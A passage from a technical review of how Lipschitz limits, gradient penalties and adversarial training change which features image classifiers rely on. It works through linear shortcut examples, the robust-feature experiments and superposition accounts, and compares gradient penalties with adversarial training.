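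If a limit only rescaled a network, the best-calibrated scale would be the same whether the limit set it during training or a multiplier set it afterward. Among networks trained with fixed limits, the best calibrated had a limit of about 32, but the best multiplier for the network trained at a limit of 1 was only about 1.85. Chiron and colleagues attribute most of this mismatch to the lower accuracy of the tightly constrained network, since a less accurate network should be less confident.

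LiST searches during training for the Lipschitz limit at which the network is calibrated. After each pass through the data, it finds the best temperature T on held-out images and divides the limit by it, which lowers the limit if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10 the limit settled at about 34.7, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to results within 3% of each other. With only 1,000 training images, it settled at 5.2. The Lipschitz constant at which a penalty stops being harmless therefore depends on the amount of training data, even for one task and one architecture.

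Another experiment also suggests that the final scale determines which solution a network learns. Béthune and colleagues trained two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, starting one at τ = 1 and the other at τ = 4 and moving both to τ = 2. Each network was right on about 77% of held-out images, and the two gave the same answer on 93.5% of all held-out images, so they shared most of their mistakes. However, none of these experiments altered any features, so they show that a limit changes decisions but don't identify which features are responsible.

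### A loud shortcut

A linear model is simple enough to show which features a penalty favors. Let the score be f(x) = w·x. Its input gradient is the weight vector w at every input, and its Lipschitz constant is the length of w. Training minimizes

average of (w·x − y)² + λ‖w‖²

Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to a linear model's squared error. This weight penalty is also a Jacobian penalty, because the Jacobian of a linear model is its weights. Training with Gaussian input noise of variance λ adds exactly the same term to the expected squared error, because a linear function has no curvature.

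Let the core feature be y itself and the shortcut be 3z, where z is ±1 and agrees with y 90% of the time, so x = (y, 3z). The shortcut is "loud" because the input has to move three times as far to reverse it. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives

(1 + λ)w₁ + 2.4w₂ = 1

2.4w₁ + (9 + λ)w₂ = 2.4

where 2.4 is 3 times the average of yz, which is 0.8. Without a penalty the solution is (1, 0): the core feature fits every label exactly, and the shortcut has nothing to add.

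At λ = 1 the weights are about (0.298, 0.169). The core feature contributes 0.298 to the score and the shortcut contributes 3 × 0.169 = 0.506, so the shortcut determines the output whenever the two conflict. The shortcut overtakes the core feature at λ ≈ 0.52. At λ = 1 the gradient's length has fallen from 1 to 0.342, so anyone measuring only sensitivity would count the penalty as a success.

The weights (0.342, 0) have the same gradient length and classify every example correctly, as expected from the rescaling argument. But their squared error is 0.433, compared with 0.181 for the solution that relies on the shortcut. Even when an example is classified correctly, squared loss is large if the score is too small. The shortcut produces three times as much score per unit of weight, so relying on it reduces the average error, even though it gives the wrong answer on 10% of examples.

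### A faint shortcut

The scales can also be reversed. Suppose whoever labeled the photographs also left a faint mark on each one, recording the label even when it was wrong. The shortcut is then 0.1y, and the core feature is z, which agrees with the recorded label 90% of the time. Without a penalty, the model uses only the mark, with a weight of 10, because the mark fits the labels perfectly. When the penalty strength λ exceeds about 0.0046, the core feature contributes more than the mark does.

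| Example | λ | Core contributes | Shortcut contributes | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud shortcut | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loud shortcut | 0.1 | 0.786 | 0.169 | 0.788 |
| Loud shortcut | 1 | 0.298 | 0.506 | 0.342 |
| Faint shortcut | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Faint shortcut | 0.001 | 0.173 | 0.783 | 7.83 |
| Faint shortcut | 0.1 | 0.698 | 0.040 | 0.805 |

At λ = 1, the same penalty makes one model adopt the loud shortcut and the other abandon the faint one. Accuracy on conflict cases falls from 100% to 0% in the first model and rises from 0% to 100% in the second. Accuracy on ordinary data falls from 100% to 90% in both, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

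The mathematics contains no reference to which feature is the core one. Call the scale of the perfectly predictive feature a and that of the imperfect one b, and let ρ be the imperfect feature's correlation with the label, here 0.8. The imperfect feature takes over at

λ = a²b²(1 − ρ²) / (ρb² − a²)

provided that ρb² is greater than a². Otherwise no penalty, however strong, makes it win. With 90% agreement, the imperfect feature needs a scale only about 12% larger than the perfect one's to win eventually. If the two scales are equal, the better predictor stays ahead at every λ. The penalty thus selects for scale and predictive value together, whatever the features mean. Moayeri and colleagues have proved a related result for adversarial training.

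Whether a penalty helps therefore depends on the data. Imperceptible adversarial perturbations exploit faint features by definition, so a penalty should discourage reliance on those features. The same reasoning doesn't apply to backgrounds, because their scale is large.

### Penalizing the output instead of the slope

A penalty on the size of the output behaves quite differently. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyze a method called spectral decoupling, which adds a multiple of f(x)² to the loss. With squared loss, the total (f − y)² + λf² equals

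(1 + λ)(f − y/(1 + λ))²

plus a constant. The model therefore trains as if every label were smaller by a factor of 1 + λ, and a linear model responds by shrinking all its weights by that factor. In the loud example with λ = 1, the weights would be (0.5, 0), and the core feature would still decide every case. This penalty lowers the Lipschitz constant by pure rescaling.

The result depends on the loss. Under cross-entropy, the same output penalty moves the decision boundary because it discourages the very large scores that would otherwise keep lowering the loss. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the penalty raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background in Waterbirds from 70.8% to 80.5%. They argue that the penalty pushes the network toward equal margins on all examples. A model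 that relies on a shortcut has large margins where the shortcut works and small ones where it fails, so equal margins favor a core feature that always predicts the label.

Lim and colleagues are less optimistic. They prove that in linear networks, as the output penalty grows, the decision boundary under cross-entropy approaches the one under squared loss, which can also rely on shortcuts. The two results make different assumptions about the data. Puli and colleagues assume that the core feature determines the label exactly and appears in the input without noise, while Lim and colleagues let the inputs vary randomly around the center of each cluster.

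### How the norm changes the division of labor

When several features each fit the labels perfectly, the fit doesn't determine how much the model uses each one. For example, if a linear model receives the input x = (y, 3y), where y is the label, any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Adding a vanishingly small penalty leads to the solution with the smallest norm.

| Norm of the gradient that is smallest | Weights | Share of output from y | Share of output from 3y |
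|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (square root of the sum of squares) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| L1 (sum of absolute values) | (0, 1/3) | 0 | 1 |
| L∞ (largest absolute value) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Under L2, each feature's share is proportional to the square of its scale, and under L∞ it is proportional to the scale itself. Under L1, the largest feature gets the entire share, so only L1 makes the model ignore the smaller one. Because the L1 norm on gradients is dual to the L∞ norm on perturbations, the L1 solution is also the exact fit whose output changes least in the worst case when each input can change by at most a fixed amount.

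In photographs, the choice of norm determines whether a feature's area affects its scale. Suppose a background and a bird have the same contrast per pixel, but the background covers 100 times as many pixels. The background's scale is then ten times the bird's in Euclidean length, but equal to it when measured by the largest change to any pixel. A Euclidean penalty should therefore push a network harder toward using large backgrounds than a penalty matched to per-pixel perturbations would, at least in a linear model.

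Yet in this example, if the weights start at zero, an L2 penalty only makes the final weights smaller, in the same proportions. Gradient descent changes the weights only along the input vectors, which are all multiples of (1, 3), so the weights stay on that line. Without a penalty they stop at (0.1, 0.3), the L2 solution, and with a penalty of any strength λ they stop at (1, 3)/(10 + λ). If the weights start at (1, 0), they already fit perfectly, so unpenalized training leaves them there, and the smaller feature provides all the output. A small L2 penalty would gradually move them toward (0.1, 0.3).

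### Penalties that are already present

Something similar can happen in more realistic data. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, using cross-entropy and no penalty. Each example had a core feature equal to the label y, a shortcut feature equal to 10z, where z agreed with y 90% of the time, and 298 noise inputs. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but less than 40% on test data where z agreed with y only 10% of the time.

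The noise inputs make this possible. On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves toward the separating weights with the smallest L2 norm for a given margin. With only the two informative inputs, that solution would use the core feature alone, because the other input can't classify the exceptions. With hundreds of noise inputs, the model can apply the shortcut to most examples and memorize the noise in the rest. This takes less total weight than using the core feature, since the shortcut needs only a tenth of the weight for the same score. Gradient descent therefore has a built-in bias toward low sensitivity, which here leads to the shortcut.

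In a version with 800 inputs, a very weak explicit L2 penalty raised test accuracy to about 50% by reducing the memorization, although the model still relied on the shortcut. Stronger penalties lowered test accuracy below its level with no penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that when the weights must stay small, the model can use only the loud feature, as in the example above.

Random variation in the inputs can act as a penalty too. For a linear network trained with squared loss on clusters of examples in perpendicular directions, Lim and colleagues derive a weight for each direction of size

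πm / (s² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its center from zero, and s² is the average variance within clusters. The variance s² sits exactly where λ would in ridge regression. If it is tiny, the weight is 1/m whatever the cluster's share, and every cluster gets the right score. If it is large, common clusters get higher scores than rare ones. The researchers saw the same pattern in a small ReLU network, whose boundary tilted toward the more common clusters only when the variance was large.

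The contribution to the score is the weight times m, or πm²/(s² + πm²), which always rises with m. This fits a preference for large-scale features, even though the weights themselves can fall as m grows, which the paper notes as a limitation and which seems to contradict that preference.

Stopping training too soon has an effect comparable to that of a strong penalty. In the loud example without any penalty, the first step of gradient descent from zero goes in the direction (1, 2.4), so the shortcut contributes 7.2 times as much as the core feature. Training learns one combination of the two features about 29 times as fast as the other, and learning the slower one corrects the reliance on the shortcut.

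### What does not carry over to deep networks

In a network with nonlinear layers, the gradient is no longer the weight vector and varies from input to input, so penalties on the weights, on the gradients at the training points and on the global Lipschitz constant become three different penalties. A deep network can also respond to a feature in some regions of input space and ignore it in others, as the toy bird network does with its backgrounds, while a linear model uses the same weight for a feature at every input.

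Feature scale is also harder to define for real images. In the examples above, each feature is a single coordinate, and reversing it takes the same distance for every input. A bird's shape has no fixed direction in pixel space, and turning one bird into another may take a small change in one photograph and a large change in the next. Measuring a real feature's scale would require altering that feature alone, and the difficulty of doing so is also the main obstacle to measuring how much a network relies on it.

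Linear and nonlinear networks may differ even without a penalty. The unpenalized linear model in the loud example doesn't use the shortcut at all, whereas the nonlinear networks that Hermann and colleagues trained favored larger-scale features. This bias grew with depth. The researchers also derived it mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, where scale biases the ReLU version but not the linear one. The derivation assumes that the data vary little within each class and approximates the ReLU network with polynomials, so it explains the experiments but doesn't cover the networks engineers use in practice.

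Lim and colleagues find a bias in linear networks too, probably because their inputs vary randomly in every direction, which acts like a penalty. Hermann and colleagues' artificial inputs contained only the two features. A deep network that already relies on a loud shortcut without a penalty has no equivalent of the switch at λ ≈ 0.52, and adding a penalty may leave that reliance largely unchanged.

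## Do adversarially trained networks learn different features?

In a linear model, a sensitivity penalty makes the model rely less on small-scale features and more on large-scale ones. Deep networks are harder to analyze, and most of the evidence comes from adversarial training of image classifiers, much of it published between 2018 and 2022. That evidence gives good reason to think adversarial training changes which features a classifier relies on. Its effect on the features that the hidden layers represent is less clear, and researchers disagree about why ordinary networks are so fragile.

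### One strong feature against many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyzes an artificial dataset with two classes, labeled y = ±1. The first input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs and η is 0.04. The sign of a single weak input matches the label only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is four standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.997% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore use the average, since the first input is wrong on 5% of examples.

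An adversary that can move every input by up to 0.08 can shift the mean of the weak inputs from 0.04 to −0.04 for a positive example, so their average almost always has the wrong sign. The first input moves only from 1 to 0.92 and keeps its sign.

In a linear classifier, a weak input with weight w adds 0.04w to the correct score on average, but the adversary can subtract 0.08w. Its average contribution under attack is then −0.04w, so adversarial training does best by setting its weight to zero. The first input still contributes 0.82w on average under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove this result for the soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. Ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy but less than 1% under attack, and adversarial training gives 95% with or without an attack. They also prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on these data gets at most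 19% under attack, regardless of how it was trained or on how much data.

Whether a feature is robust depends on which perturbations are allowed, so the choice of norm affects which features adversarial training favors. The adversary above can change all 10,000 weak inputs at once because its budget limits each input separately. In Euclidean length, reversing their average takes a step of 8, while reversing the first input takes a step of 2. With a Euclidean budget of 1.5, a classifier that used the weak inputs would still be right about 99.4% of the time, and one that used only the first input would always be wrong. Adversarial training with that budget would therefore favor the weak inputs, which the per-input budget eliminates.

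Tsipras and colleagues found similar behavior in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to inputs only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to inputs below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated inputs alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding more weakly correlated inputs raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness.

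### Datasets made of robust or non-robust features

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some of them, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found an indirect way to do something close to this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive when an adversary chooses the worst allowed perturbation of every input. A useful, non-robust feature, like the average of the weak inputs above, is useful only without such perturbations.

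To make a dataset containing mostly robust features, they used the following procedure on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network adversarially, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5.
2. Choose a training image as the target and an unrelated training image as the starting point.
3. Adjust the pixels of the starting image for 1,000 steps, until the robust network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it does to the target.
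4. Give the resulting image the target's label.

Because the starting image is chosen independently of the label, features that the robust network ignores should carry little information about the label in the new dataset. The researchers then trained new networks on this dataset in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

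| Training method and images | Accuracy | Under attack, length 0.25 | Under attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without adversarial examples or a sensitivity penalty, so its robustness must have come from the images. The control rules out the rebuilding process as the cause. This is strong evidence that adversarial training does more than smooth a fixed solution, because smoothing would not leave anything in the data that a second network could learn. Still, the network's 48.20% accuracy under attack is far below the 82.48% reached with adversarial training. Part of the gap reflects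 a mismatch between the datasets, since the same network reached about 62% under attack on new rebuilt images.

The second experiment did the reverse. The researchers perturbed each training image by at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then relabeled the image with the class the network had predicted. The new dataset looks mislabeled to a person, but networks trained on it did well on the original, correctly labeled test images. When the new classes were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

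In the more demanding version, the new class was always the next one in the list, so every image of one class got the same wrong label. A network could fit this dataset by using robust features to learn the shifted labels, or by using the perturbations. On an ordinary test image, the robust features would then predict the next class, and the non-robust features would predict the true one. The network predicted the true class for 43.7% of test images. When the perturbations came from a robust network, accuracy fell to 5.8%, and the new network had mostly learned the shifted labels. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4% with perturbations from an ordinary network.

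These results show that ordinary networks can learn from non-robust features even when robust ones are available. They don't show how much a network relies on each kind in unmodified photographs, because the perturbations may make the non-robust features much stronger than they naturally are.

Ilyas and colleagues also derive, with a small approximation, what adversarial training does to a classifier of two normally distributed classes. Ordinary training gives each independent direction a weight of m/s², where m is the mean of the positive class and s² is the variance. Adversarial training with a small Euclidean budget leaves m unchanged but replaces s² with

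s²/2 + c + √(cs² + s⁴/4)

where c grows with the budget. Suppose one direction has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.001. The second is faint but very reliable, and in ordinary training it contributes ten times as much to the average score. At c = 0.1 it contributes about a ninth as much. It never disappears completely, unlike the weak inputs in the earlier example, where the budget applied to each input separately.

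### Are non-robust features real?

In a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues in the journal *Distill*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit a useful feature. They fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have more than one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the ones that use no feature "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Training could remove such a blind spot without changing the network's features.

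Gabriel Goh raised two other problems, one of which is leakage. A perturbation toward a random class may slightly change the robust features too, so a network could learn from those. Goh found that leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy in the random-label experiment. It does not explain the 43.7% well, because in that experiment the robust features point mainly to the wrong class.

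The other problem is that the definition could count a feature as useful but non-robust because it adds a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one. Adversarial training might then just remove the fragile part, leaving the network with the same useful feature in a smoother form. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows this but argue that their experiments rule it out as the full explanation. If the perturbations had changed only useless components, networks trained on the perturbed images would not have recognized ordinary test images.

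Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later objected, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, that non-robust features are of little use for learning without labels. They found this in all three methods they tested: contrastive learning, which trains a network to match different versions of the same image; masked image modeling, which fills in hidden parts of an image; and diffusion models, which remove noise. Robust features, by contrast, transferred well. The paper concludes that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts specific to one way of training than to general properties of images.

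This makes it less likely that every learner would find the same non-robust features in photographs. The evidence about supervised classifiers mostly still holds, since those networks do use such features. The same paper reports that encoders trained on robust features, without labels, were still largely non-robust under AutoAttack. Restricting the available features is therefore not always enough to make a network robust, which is consistent with the gap in the table above.

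### Rebuilding images and transferring to new tasks

A network could change which features it relies on by changing only its last layer, so separate tests are needed to tell whether the hidden layers changed. One test is inversion, the procedure used to build the robust dataset, which adjusts a starting image until its hidden activations match those of a target image. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) found that the representations of robust networks are approximately invertible, meaning that an image with the same hidden activations as the target also tends to look like it. With an ordinary network, the adjusted image usually still looks like the starting image.

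Part of this contrast follows from low sensitivity. If small pixel changes can move the hidden activations only a little, matching the activations of a very different image requires large pixel changes. But low sensitivity alone doesn't explain why those changes resemble the target image rather than noise.

Robust representations are also useful for other tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on 12 other classification tasks and on detecting and outlining objects. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. This suggests they learned different features, because there is no obvious reason why a smoother but less accurate copy of an ordinary network would do better on other tasks.

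### Similarity across architectures

If adversarial training rules out many of the features a network could use, networks with different architectures should become more alike. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You’ve Trained One You’ve Trained Them All*, tested this with inversion, which rebuilds an image from a network's response to it. In natural photographs, features occur together, so two networks can respond similarly to a dog even if one uses its fur and the other its ears. An image rebuilt from the first network's response should contain mainly the features that network uses. If the second network relies on other features, it will respond differently to the rebuilt image than to the original.

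By this measure, ordinary networks with different architectures were less alike than earlier methods had suggested, and similarity increased with robustness. Jones's blog post *a better index of similarity* adds that the more robust a network is, the more similar it is to networks of every other architecture, including non-robust ones. This suggests that adversarial training mostly selects from features that ordinary networks also have, and creates few new ones. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) also found that adversarially trained networks with different architectures ignored many of the same changes to CIFAR-10 images.

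*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), a larger retest, found more mixed results. It used four measures of similarity to compare networks on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10. On rebuilt images, hidden layers became more alike as robustness increased on all three datasets. On ordinary images, all four measures rose with robustness on the full ImageNet, but only one rose significantly on the other two datasets.

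More robust networks agreed less often in their predictions on ordinary images, and small differences in accuracy could not explain the disagreement. Klabunde and colleagues then removed the last layer from robust ImageNet networks and trained new ones on the same hidden representations. The new classifiers generally agreed more than the originals did, so much of the disagreement came from the original last layers. Adversarial training can therefore make networks' representations more similar without making the networks use them in the same way.

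### Shape and texture

Many textures are fine, low-contrast patterns, so a small perturbation can plausibly disrupt them more easily than an outline. Adversarially trained networks should then rely less on texture and more on shape. Zhang and Zhu (2019) reported this shift in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, after testing both these and ordinary networks on images that had lost either their texture or their shape.

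The direction of this result fits the theory, but its size is uncertain because, as Jiang and colleagues noted, the two distortions may not do equal damage. Robust networks also retain texture. In one of Klabunde and colleagues' examples, the images rebuilt from two robust networks showed a fish's fins and texture but not the dark background behind it.

### A rival account: too many features in too few dimensions

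All of this assumes that a feature is fragile because of how it appears in the image. Another explanation is that it is fragile because of how the network stores it. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, and the directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

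Storing more features than a layer has dimensions can make its readings more sensitive. Suppose a layer stores k features as vectors of length 1, spread evenly over n dimensions, and reads each feature by taking the dot product of its vector with the activations. Raising any feature by 1 changes this reading by the dot product of the two features' vectors. The squares of these dot products add up to k/n, so a change of length 1 in the features can alter the reading by as much as √(k/n). With 20 features in 20 dimensions the maximum is 1. With 100 features it is about 2.2, and the increase comes entirely from features that are irrelevant to the one being read.

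Few features are active on ordinary inputs, so the interference stays small and the network can suppress it. An adversary can activate many interfering features together. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this could be the main cause of adversarial examples. They also use it to reinterpret the relabeling experiments, arguing that a network can learn from the perturbations because these activate interfering combinations of useful circuits.

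*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) shows that superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples, though not that it is necessary. In small linear networks, PGD's perturbations closely matched the directions predicted from interference between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples.

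In vision transformers tested on CIFAR-10, interference between the class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes well when the ten classes shared only two dimensions before the final layer. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.16 when there were ten dimensions. Strong weight decay raised the correlation again in networks without a bottleneck by reducing the number of dimensions in use. Interference in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on networks with dimensions to spare, although superposition in earlier layers might explain more.

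The two accounts predict different effects of adversarial training. If fragile features are faint patterns in the data, the network should stop using those patterns. If the problem is crowding, the network should reduce the overlap between features, which it could do by rearranging them without changing which ones it learns.

### Counting features inside robust networks

Gorton and Lewis tested the second prediction in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about half as large in the robust one.

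For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary, where entries often correspond to recognizable features. With the same number of active entries, autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust ImageNet networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but the evidence is indirect because nobody can count the true features in these networks. PGD attacks also increased the average number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the account predicts.

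Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that the two accounts describe the same process, in which adversarial training discards non-robust features and so reduces crowding by leaving fewer to store. Elimadi used the same toy network but gave 30 features an amplitude of 6.0 and the other 70 an amplitude of 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 low-amplitude features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

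The set-up makes this outcome likely. The adversary's budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1, while a faint feature never exceeds 0.2. The adversary could therefore change the input by several times the size of any faint feature. The experiment shows that dropping features can reduce superposition, but it is weak evidence that this happens in image classifiers, where features vary continuously in scale.

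Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. From each autoencoder they calculated every entry's share p of the total activation, and then the effective number of features

F = exp(−Σ p log p)

which equals the number of entries if all are used equally, and less if a few dominate. They applied this to networks trained on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10.

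Adversarial training up to doubled the number of effective features when the task had two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% when the task had ten. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a widely used image network, trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and deep layers ended up with up to four times as many. Narrowing the network removed the gain in the deep layers.

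Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features to networks with spare capacity and removes features from networks without it. This contradicts any general rule that robust networks have less superposition. It may still be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave a small network little spare capacity. However, moderate adversarial training sometimes increased F where stronger training reduced it, which doesn't fit the pattern Bereska and colleagues describe.

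*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) has the clearest comparison in a language model. Starting from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Elimadi trained one copy normally and others adversarially on the same billion tokens. The attacks changed the vectors that represent tokens by up to 10% of the vectors' average length. An attack raised the loss by 0.362 in the most robust copy and by 1.642 in the normal one.

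Autoencoders reconstructed the robust copy's activations with 2.65% less error than the normal copy's. Elimadi also tested a task in which the model must identify which of two people received something. Both copies got over 99% right, but 1,196 dictionary entries were active at the relevant words in the robust copy, compared with 1,612 in the normal one. On a second task, choosing a later year, the robust copy also used fewer entries but performed much worse, so that reduction may only reflect lost ability.

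Elimadi then looked for the smallest set of internal connections that could reproduce each copy's behavior on the first task. Recovering 70% of the effect took 512 connections in the normal copy and 1,000 in the robust copy. Recovering 85% took 1,000 in both, and recovering 95% took 16,000 in the normal copy and 2,000 in the robust copy. The robust copy therefore seems to rely less on many small contributions, much as the robust classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' example stops pooling its weak inputs. This parallel is only suggestive, because the connections in a language model are not features of its input.

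Counts like these can't show whether two networks represent the same features, because each network has its own autoencoder, and an entry in one has no fixed counterpart in the other. Bereska and colleagues propose training a single autoencoder on a robust and an ordinary network together. Entries shared by both networks would indicate features that remain after adversarial training. The other entries could show whether the robust network has replaced fragile features or kept them and added more robust versions.

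## Do plain gradient penalties and Lipschitz constraints have the same effect as adversarial training?

Penalizing input gradients or limiting the Lipschitz constant avoids adversarial training's compute-intensive search for damaging perturbations, but researchers long believed that gradient penalties gave much less robustness. Newer results show that a gradient penalty can come close to adversarial training in robustness and produce similar-looking input gradients. Little work has tested whether the two methods also lead networks to rely on the same features.

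### Why gradient penalties seemed weak

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation as a defense in small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and printed letters. The penalized networks resisted adversarial images made for other networks, and when the perturbations were large, they generally resisted them better than adversarially trained networks did. But the penalized networks seemed vulnerable to images made with their own gradients, which is a harder test.

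Eleven people also labeled images that an attack had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong answer. For digits, they agreed with the penalized network's wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. They also found more of the penalized network's mistakes reasonable than of the ordinary network's, but with so few participants these differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08).

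Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty changes the decision boundary, which suggested to them that penalized networks predict for "qualitatively different (and perhaps better) reasons". Pure rescaling could not have changed the boundary. They also suggested that adversarial training works differently and doesn't make networks more interpretable. That contrast probably reflects a weak baseline, because their adversarial training used only one attack step and left the loss gradients about as large as an ordinary network's.

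In 2019, Finlay and Oberman wrote that gradient penalties had not yet been competitive with multi-step adversarial training. Their penalty narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, their best penalized network was 81.5% accurate, compared with 83.2% for adversarial training. At 8/255, the figures were 41.3% and 54.0%. On ImageNet at 8/255, the correct class was among the penalized network's top five answers only 4.1% of the time, but the ImageNet penalty used the Euclidean norm, which doesn't match an attack that limits the change to each pixel.

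### Smooth activations close most of the gap

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, returned to the question with a Swin transformer, a modern image network. They minimized

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇ₓL‖₁

where L is the ordinary loss, ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 adjusts for how the network scales pixel values. Apart from the weights 0.8 and 1.2, this is the first-order approximation of adversarial training with a per-pixel budget. The penalized network saw only natural images. Both it and the adversarially trained network started from an ordinary pretrained network.

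| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial, three steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

Training with the penalty took 63% as much time per batch as adversarial training. A stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 to 52.5% but reduced clean accuracy to about 76%. The adversarially trained network might have done better at the two smaller budgets if its training had used those budgets.

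A network can shrink its loss gradients just by becoming more confident, so these results need a check for gradient masking. AutoAttack provides one check because it includes an attack that uses no gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also attacked the penalized network with images made for the adversarially trained one. The penalized network's accuracy was 63.6% on these images, compared with 54% on images made with its own gradients. If it had seemed robust only because its gradients were uninformative, the images made for the other network would probably have fooled it more often than those made with its own gradients.

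To find out why earlier penalties had done worse, they replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with GeLU or SiLU. These activation functions have a similar shape to ReLU but are smooth where it has a kink.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
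| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

The gradient penalty barely worked without smooth activations, which made little difference to adversarial training. Reducing a gradient penalty requires computing how the slope changes when the weights change. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so it usually stays the same when the unit's input changes slightly.

This is why a gradient penalty had no effect on the toy bird network's background weight when the landbird's background value was −0.1. Replacing the ReLU with a GeLU changes the output gradient at that input from (3, 0) to about (3, 0.79). The penalty can then reduce the background weight even though the input is outside the region where the background has its full effect on the output.

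Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results show that ReLU networks can still benefit from weaker or differently computed penalties. Their finite-difference method can detect some kinks that the gradient at a single point misses. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training with a strong penalty required an adaptive optimizer and a low initial learning rate, which may be another reason for the earlier failures.

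### Gradients change direction as well as size

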